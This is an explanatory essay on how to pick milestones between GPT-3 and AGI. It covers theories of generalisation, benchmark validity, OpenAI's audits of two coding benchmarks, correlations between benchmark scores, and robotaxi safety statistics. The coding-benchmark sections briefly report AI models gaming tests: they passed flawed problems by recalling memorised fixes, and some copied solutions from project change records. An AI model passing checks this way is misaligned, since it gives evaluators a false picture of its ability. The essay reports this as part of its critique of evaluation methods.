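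Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only valid one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles, as a practical test of the idea. A similarly titled dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because a person who learns slowly but remembers everything for decades can end up with better judgement than a quick learner, and the formula doesn't count this advantage beyond the required level of skill.

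### How far a skill carries

Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game has none, because no situation in the game is new to it. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs in labelled photographs, and can then do so in new photographs of the same kind, shows local generalisation.

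François Chollet defines broad generalisation as the ability to handle situations that nobody anticipated across a family of related tasks, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or driving in all conditions. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought that only people, and possibly some other animals, were capable of it. He saw generalisation as a spectrum, and *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) also treats generality as a matter of degree.

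On this scale, a milestone beyond GPT-3 but short of AGI would most naturally require broad generalisation, which Chollet doubted even the most advanced systems of 2019 had reached. A system that met this milestone could be very adaptable in the kitchen or on the road but unable to learn law.

A situation can be new to a system even though its developer foresaw it and wrote a rule for it. If a robot stops at a level crossing it has never seen because an engineer programmed it to stop at level crossings, it is relying on the engineer's foresight. Chollet therefore asks for "developer-aware generalisation", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. A test of this ability has to keep its tasks secret from the developers as well as out of the training data.

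GPT-3, which came out six months after Chollet's paper, is hard to place on this scale. Given a few examples in the prompt, it could do tasks that OpenAI hadn't specifically prepared it for. But its training text was so large that its developers didn't know everything in it, so a task could look new to them even though the text contained thousands of similar ones.

### Whether ability can be general at all

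Pinker doubts that "general intelligence" means anything. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so he concludes there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever when a team is trying to win would be stupid if it were trying to lose. He expected AI to bring "just better and better gadgets", and asked who would care whether the best automatic driver was also a good babysitter.

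In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (June 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence either, but he offered an example. A computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson thought nearly anyone would call such a machine superintelligent, so the concept must make sense.

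Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many fields, including quantum physics and world affairs. He added that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson answered that a sped-up simulation of Einstein would also have his talent for finding short cuts among theories. This addresses the objection about speed but not the one about breadth. To get breadth, Aaronson has to add simulations of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen. A team of specialists like this fits Pinker's view of intelligence about as well as Aaronson's.

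The two continued their debate a month later in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others. He compares the overall score to a magazine's car ratings, where a better engine often comes with a better sound system, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work. Whether AI systems' scores also rise together is a separate, statistical question. Aaronson asks what a nineteenth-century sceptic would have made of a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The general-purpose computer does all of these, though the sceptic could reasonably have objected that such different abilities have nothing in common.

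Developments since then favour Aaronson on this point. Pinker wrote in 2022 that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. Three years later, GPT-5 earned points in nine of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, a wide range for a gadget. Its zero for long-term memory storage supports Pinker's view that intelligence isn't a single substance that a system has more or less of. But AGI doesn't require such a substance, only that one system cover the range, by whatever combination of mechanisms.

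One mathematical objection is that no learner can be good at everything. It is based on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, a program might see three binary digits and have to predict the fourth. If all 16 possible four-digit sequences are equally likely, each set of three digits is followed by 0 as often as by 1, so even the best method is right only half the time.

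The theorem rules out a universal intelligence, but AGI only has to match people on the tasks that people do. Those tasks come from a world with stable regularities, and a method that exploits these regularities can beat guessing on nearly all of the tasks. Chollet accepts that human intelligence is therefore specialised too. People easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple computer rule at finding the longest one. He concludes that one can only measure intelligence relative to a stated range of tasks, and that human tasks are the sensible range.

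One can accept all this and still think that enough skills amount to generality in practice, since how efficiently a system learned hardly matters if it can do nearly everything people need. Aaronson comes close to this view when he says that we can regard aeroplanes and smartphones as mere tools only because we can still do so many tasks that they can't. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when one only wants the task done, but he objects that a longer list of known tasks, such as SuperGLUE's, still tests only skills for which the developers could prepare.

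The ability to learn new skills matters more when tasks change quickly. A system with fixed skills could translate ordinary letters for years, but an accounting system would need to learn new rules whenever a government rewrote its tax law. Its developers could retrain it each time. Chollet's distinction allows them to be counted as part of the system, which then generalises very well, but people are doing some of the learning. A company that retrained its model for every new kind of work might offer a service that customers could hardly distinguish from AGI, but it would still need engineers to do the retraining.

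## What makes a benchmark a sound test of general ability

A benchmark score can help place a system between GPT-3 and AGI only if it is evidence of some ability beyond the test itself. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, since nobody can observe a personality directly, and they call the quality a good test needs "construct validity". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the term to language model benchmarks, which have high construct validity if their scores support claims about what they are meant to measure.

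A benchmark can be divided into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. Someone who concludes from a high score that a model can reason is relying on all three. The word problems may cover only a small part of reasoning, and exact matching may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

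### How a high score can mislead

A model can do well on a test by using a feature of the data that has little to do with the ability being tested. Robert Geirhos and colleagues called this "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). One of their examples is a network that recognises cows in photographs but fails when the cows are not on grass, because it has learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow. A test doesn't reveal the problem if its photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, since the cows in both are standing on grass.

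Contamination, which can be accidental, is another cause. Models score significantly lower on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K than on the originals, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that the originals had leaked into training data. They add that a popular benchmark can lose its value even if no model sees the questions, because researchers keep the techniques that raise the score, and over the years their methods come to fit that test. Developers can also train a model on the kind of task in the test, which, as Chollet argued, improves its skill without showing much about its ability to learn.

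Scoring can be wrong by rejecting good answers or accepting bad ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a structured format such as JSON, so a correct answer may be rejected for a formatting error. Changing the harness can also change a model's score substantially, as it did on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, had both contamination and faulty scoring. For each problem, the model receives a public report of a bug or missing feature (an "issue") from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before the fix. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. OpenAI chose the 500 from 1,699 problems in the older SWE-bench, after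 three software engineers independently checked each one for unfair tests and vague instructions.

In the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026, the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

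In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered more than the instructions did. One set of tests checked the fixes for three separate bugs in a mathematical function, although the model had been told about only one. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

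The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass them without luck or inside knowledge, and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model. If a forecaster had chosen 90% as a milestone, a model could have reached it only by passing some of the flawed problems.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. To look for more cases of memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns to try to draw out what they remembered of each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.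 Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

The figure of 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Unfair tests make a problem harder to pass, so flawed problems would be overrepresented among those that o3 failed. The engineers also didn't review the 362 problems that o3 solved, some of which may have tests that accept bad solutions, so the true share of flawed problems is probably higher than 16.4%. GPT-5's questioning of the models shows that they had memorised some solutions, but OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores.

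OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents examined these in detail, a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the estimate is accurate only if the filter missed very few broken ones.

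A model can pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Only 482 tasks were not among the 249 that the engineers called broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought the main fault in about 69 tasks was that the tests were too lenient and let incomplete solutions through, which leaves at least 36 passes to explain. The model may have guessed, remembered or copied what the tests required, or the engineers may have been too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

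### How common the weaknesses are

The two coding benchmarks are unusual mainly because they were checked so closely. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same 21 questions about each paper.

| What the experts found | Share of the benchmarks |
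|---|---|
| The authors define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| That definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The authors give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The authors compare the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| The authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The number of problems matters when a milestone is a precise score. If we treat 500 problems as a random sample of a larger set, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. A model that scores 81% might do no better on the larger set than one that scores 79%.

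The experts' answers were partly matters of judgement. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without submitting them to a conference. It largely records what authors wrote about their benchmarks, and a test can be valid even if nobody wrote down why, although the SWE-bench audits are a reason not to assume that an undocumented test is valid.

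### Whether a finite test can stand for general ability

Even if all these faults were repaired, an objection that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made in 2021 would still apply. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, they criticised researchers for treating success on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, or on GLUE as progress towards general ability. Any dataset is a finite selection that particular people made in a particular context, so a high score shows ability only on what those people selected.

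A test can measure general ability without containing every task, just as a pollster can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand of them. Bean and colleagues also treat a benchmark as a sample, and recommend drawing its questions at random, or at random within each category, from the full range of possible tasks. More than a quarter of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. Their example is AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

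The reply works when there is a list to sample from, such as a pollster's register of voters. No such list exists for all cognitive tasks, so someone has to choose what to include, and Raji and colleagues' objection applies to that choice. The objection is weaker against a milestone short of AGI, because such a test can sample a stated range, such as the non-physical tasks in 50 occupations, as long as nobody claims that the result holds for all tasks.

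Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, makes a similarly limited claim about GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. He is confident that models that do well on it can answer other questions of the same kind, but not that they can do the work of a scientist with a PhD.

GPT-3 seemed to offer another way around the problem because it needed only a few examples of each task. Forecasters who extrapolated its scores disagreed about how much this helped. Optimists argued that thousands of training examples can teach a model tricks that work only on one benchmark, but a handful is too few to do so. The benchmark could then be treated as a fair sample of the questions one might ask, and a model that answered them could probably answer others that seemed equally hard.

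The opposing argument was that a few examples are too few to specify a task. The model has to fill in the rest from patterns in its training text, and in unusual cases its answer may depend on details of the prompt. People at work fill such gaps by knowing what their employer is trying to achieve, and short benchmark questions hardly test that knowledge. The Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences marked with their grammatical structure, was a discouraging precedent. Models eventually made fewer errors on it than its human annotators were thought to have made, but analysing sentences correctly did not give the models the other abilities that accompany grammar in people.

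Neither side could settle the matter in 2020, but the optimistic argument has since weakened. Few-shot prompting prevents only one kind of preparation for a test, and the argument assumed that the developers had not prepared the model in any other way. GPT-5.2 had seen solutions from SWE-bench Verified in training and could recall them without any examples in its prompt.

### Real work with real stakes

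One response is to replace artificial tests with real work. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, the software engineer Steve Newman wrote that a good milestone should be clearly defined, indicate a real effect on the economy or society, measure the thing of interest directly, and be immune to "degenerate solutions", which satisfy the milestone's wording but not its intent.

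Newman's example of an indirect measure is the bar exam. GPT-4 passed it, but he thought the model lacked the memory, sustained reasoning and factual accuracy that a practising lawyer needs. As with chess, success on the exam is a sign of wider ability in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Newman thinks it is no coincidence that AI had often exceeded expectations on artificial problems such as chess and the bar exam but repeatedly fallen short of them on self-driving cars.

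Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book written by a simple program called Racter. It would have met the milestone "an AI publishes a work of fiction", but people were interested in it only because a computer had written it. Newman therefore excludes scientific results that a journal would publish only because an AI produced them. He also wants to see several results in different fields before ruling out luck.

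He proposes about ten milestones, and most of them involve ordinary work:

- resolving a large share of the open issues in public software projects
- completing jobs on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork
- deciding on refunds while talking to customers who may try to trick the system, with no more supervision than a human employee has
- serving as an executive assistant who answers letters and books travel
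- writing a good novel without a human editor
- doing the laundry in a stranger's house that neither the robot nor its developers have seen before

For most of these milestones, the work changes as AI improves. Once AI can resolve a certain kind of software issue, people will use it to do so, and the issues left open will be the ones it can't resolve. The share of open issues it can handle will therefore stay close to zero, however capable it becomes. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting". He considered freezing a set of issues at one date, but saw two problems. The projects' maintainers would no longer be there to judge the solutions, and the real solutions might end up in training data. SWE-bench is a frozen set that uses automatic tests instead of maintainers, and OpenAI's audits found both problems in it.

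Newman concludes that only two of his milestones meet all his criteria: doing the laundry and getting a top score in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. The Putnam is a surprising choice because, although it is clearly defined and easy to score, it is an exam, like the bar exam, and winning it has no direct effect on the economy. The laundry is a better fit, though a robot could do it without being able to read.

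### Do scores on different tests rise together?

If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, a single score can perhaps stand for many abilities. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to such correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Definitions of AGI mostly concern the number and level of abilities, so evidence for one kind of generality need not be evidence for the other.

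AI benchmarks correlate strongly with one another. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another almost as well when the two cover different fields as when they cover the same one.

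For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Rankings on reasoning tests often matched rankings on knowledge tests as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. This suggests that either the tests don't separate the two abilities or models that are better at one are usually better at the other. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

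A benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly.

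Statisticians can look for a common cause with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a much smaller second one that is barely distinguishable from chance. Models that score high on the second component, which Epoch AI named after Anthropic's Claude models, tend to be good at tasks that require a series of actions but bad at vision and mathematics. Other studies disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found a single factor.

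### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores

Epoch AI uses the common factor to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then:

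score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The table shows the formula's scores for two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (D = 130) | Harder benchmark (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 27% | 5% |
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

Between 150 and 160, scores on the easier benchmark rise by only 7 points because it is nearly saturated, while scores on the harder one rise by 23. In practice, a computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. An old model that took only the easier test can still be compared with a new one that took only the harder test, because the scores of models that took both show how much harder the second is. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that combines 41 benchmarks in this way. According to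 Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and it has no maximum.

The index is useful because it can compare models released years apart, after older tests have become saturated, but it is less useful for deciding how large a leap is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of a step on the index depends on the statistical model, so an ECI of 150 could serve as a milestone, but ECI scores can't show that one model is twice as far beyond GPT-3 as another.

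A correlation between benchmarks does not show that any one of them measures generality. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure vocabulary. Similarly, later AI models do better on many tests because they have had more computation and better training. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between tests when the results cover a long period. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of overall ability from their comparisons.

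A correlation can also disappear once people rely on it. If a developer trains a model for one test, its score on that test goes up, but its scores on other tests may not. Most of the models in these studies are also language models that learned from similar text. A driving system or a chess program would not fit the pattern, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

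A common factor also describes only differences between models. If every model scores zero on a test, that test can't correlate with anything, and the ability it measures has no influence on the factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. An analysis of such models could find a strong general factor without revealing that they all lack an ability nearly every person has.

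### Criteria for judging a candidate

The cases above suggest eight criteria for a benchmark or milestone between GPT-3 and AGI.

| Criterion | What to check | A test that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 fails for a reason that matters | A better prompt, a different tokenizer or an added camera would not be enough to pass | Restoring reversed words |
| The tasks are unseen | Neither the questions nor the answers were available during training | SWE-bench Verified |
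| No special training | The developers did not train the system for this kind of task | Dota 2, after 45,000 years of practice |
| Breadth | Passing takes several abilities that don't depend on one another | Chess |
| A human baseline | A stated group of people did the same tasks under the same conditions | MMLU, whose expert score is partly an educated guess |
| Measured reliability | The system repeats the tasks, and the failures count | HumanEval with 100 attempts per problem |
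| Clear resolution | Two judges who disagree about AI would still give the same verdict | Writing a good novel |
| Less than AGI | A system that lacks some important human ability could still pass | A Turing test with unlimited time and expert judges |

The first and last criteria decide whether a candidate lies between GPT-3 and AGI. The other six affect how much we learn when a system passes. Breadth and the ban on special training matter most if the system that makes the leap must keep GPT-3's range. If the aim is to track the whole field, a narrow system built for the purpose can also pass, so both criteria can be relaxed.

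No candidate is likely to do well on all eight, because some of them conflict. Keeping the tasks secret protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the scoring. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because it had access to the problems, tests and reference solutions. A secret benchmark might have equally bad tests, and forecasters would have to trust its owner to find them. An independent auditor with access to the tasks would help, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

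Realistic work is hard to score clearly. Two customers may disagree about whether an assistant handled a complaint well, and automatic tests like SWE-bench's can reject good work. Human baselines are also expensive for such work, because they require paying skilled people for days or weeks of work on each task.

Measuring high reliability requires many trials. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds more than 99% of the time, one needs to see it succeed 299 times in a row. This is practical for a question that takes a minute, but 299 month-long projects would take almost 25 years of work at human speed. A milestone made of long tasks will therefore probably have to rely on weaker evidence of reliability.

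The broader a benchmark is, the harder it is to ensure that a system can pass it without being AGI. If a test covered most economically valuable work, a system that outperformed people on it without supervision would already be AGI under OpenAI's charter. A lower pass mark would let less capable systems pass, but they might do so by completing the easy tasks in every field and none of the hard ones.

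## Safe autonomous driving as the milestone

Forecasters who distrusted exams as evidence often proposed driving as the milestone because self-driving cars kept missing their makers' deadlines. A driving system also has to succeed almost every time, since a single failure can kill someone. But the claim that self-driving cars "work" can refer to several achievements, including some that companies reached years ago and the hardest, which nobody has reached.

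### What the car has to do

SAE International, an engineering association that publishes standards, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road all the time |
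| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions, and stops safely if it can't go on | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a typical person could | Nothing |

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it can drive, which may include only certain streets, speeds, hours or weather. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi service that covers San Francisco can both be at Level 4, so the level means little unless one also knows the domain. A Level 5 system doesn't have to drive in a blizzard that would stop a competent person, but its domain can't exclude a country road just because nobody has mapped it.

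Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, which operates at Level 4. In October 2020, five months after GPT-3 appeared, it opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Driverless taxis were therefore already possible in 2020, so a benchmark for a major leap had to require more. One option was proof that such cars are safer than human drivers in the cities where they operate. A far more demanding option was Level 5.

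### How many miles it takes to prove safety

At the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). Once a fleet has driven so far without a fatal crash that this chance is only 5%, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below r. Solving for n gives:

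n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3.0 ÷ r

The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so n, the distance required without a fatal crash, is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single fatal crash, even one caused by another driver, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the calculation counts every death.

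Estimating the death rate is harder than showing that it is below a limit. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths before its measured rate was within 20% of the true one. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only a hundred cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, covering that distance would take 14 years.

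Researchers can get an answer much sooner from less severe crashes because they are more common. Waymo calculated the first three human rates below for the places where its cars drive. The last is RAND's national figure.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| A crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
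| A crash with a serious injury or a death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| A death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Using minor crashes as evidence about deaths assumes that a system that avoids minor crashes also avoids fatal ones. That is plausible on city streets, where the same mistake can cause a bruise or a death depending on luck. It is less safe to assume for freeways, because a system could be excellent at low-speed manoeuvres and still fail to detect a stationary lorry at 65 miles per hour.

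### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas. The approximate intervals in the table are calculated from the numbers of crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

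| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row is based on only about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage still too small for a significant result.

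The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash. People driving the same distance would have had 404 injury crashes at intersections, while Waymo's cars had 15. For crashes with pedestrians, the numbers are 93 and 7. The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, from 169 to 88, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of these a person probably drove into the back of a Waymo. Better driving by the car in front can prevent only some of those crashes.

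Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, using a peer-reviewed method. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles. They found that Waymo had 91% fewer intersection crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers (interval 76% to 98%), and did not do significantly worse in any type of crash. Outsiders can check the newer figures because companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo publishes its mileage.

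The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison that used insurance claims in place of police reports. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers did. An insurer has its own reasons to get such numbers right, so their agreement with the crash-report results is more reassuring than a second analysis of the same reports would be.

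### Disputes about the human baseline

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Critics would prefer a comparison with attentive, sober drivers, but Waymo has no good way to make this comparison because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare robotaxis with the drivers it actually has, but someone who wants to know whether AI can drive as well as a competent person should compare them with attentive, sober drivers.

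Waymo's safety advantage is only partly due to the many old cars on the road with poor brakes and few safety features. When the Swiss Re study compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human rate accordingly. This correction favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74%.

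Empty seats can't explain much of the 82% reduction in injury crashes, although a car without passengers has fewer people in it to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is sitting in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

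Location is harder to adjust for. After Waymo adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, the injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, more than three times the 1.95 in Phoenix. An error in that adjustment could change the result noticeably, and Waymo can't adjust for the time of day with the available data.

None of these disputes seems large enough to overturn the finding that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people on the streets where they drive. However, Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The comparison omits freeways and cities that get much snow.

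A robotaxi company can lower its crash rate per mile by keeping its cars off the roads when driving is difficult. Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. The human baseline includes people who drove through such storms, some of them with good reason.

A test could answer the objection by counting refused trips as failures. A judge could draw trips at random from a government travel survey, including trips on freeways, in snow, on farm tracks and in towns that no robotaxi company has mapped. To show a success rate above 99%, a car would again need to complete 299 trips in a row without a failure. The result would be weak evidence about deaths, but it would measure how close a system is to driving wherever a person can.

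### Where the cars drive

Waymo does not disclose its fleet sizes, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a September 2026 Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Including smaller cities, the total is at least 3,600 cars and roughly 4,000 square kilometres. In October, Waymo announced an expansion of nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The combined area is about 0.05% of the land area of the United States, though a far larger share of Americans live there.

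Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In California alone, it completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in September. Waymo would do well on a random sample of trips within central San Francisco, but not on a random sample of trips across the United States.

Tesla has a smaller service without a human monitor in the car. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the service was operating in seven cities in Texas and Florida by early November. In Austin and Dallas, the public can also ride in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab the day after it launched.

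Tesla announced in September that its cars had driven a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). At the human crash rates in Waymo's comparison, people driving that distance would have about four injury crashes and a one-in-five chance of a crash with a serious injury. Even a perfect record over a million miles would therefore be almost no evidence about serious injuries. It also matters what Tesla counts as unsupervised, because remote human drivers had been involved in some earlier rides (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

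### Failures that don't show up as crashes

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes similar events in the spring, after which Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct the software. The department said the new incidents happened despite those corrections.

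Waymo has since stopped using freeways across the country and issued two further recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It reported no injuries or collisions from the closed lanes, so these events wouldn't have raised its crash rate even if its comparison had covered freeways. A crash rate measures only harm that has happened, and a car may drive past construction workers at speed many times without hitting anyone.

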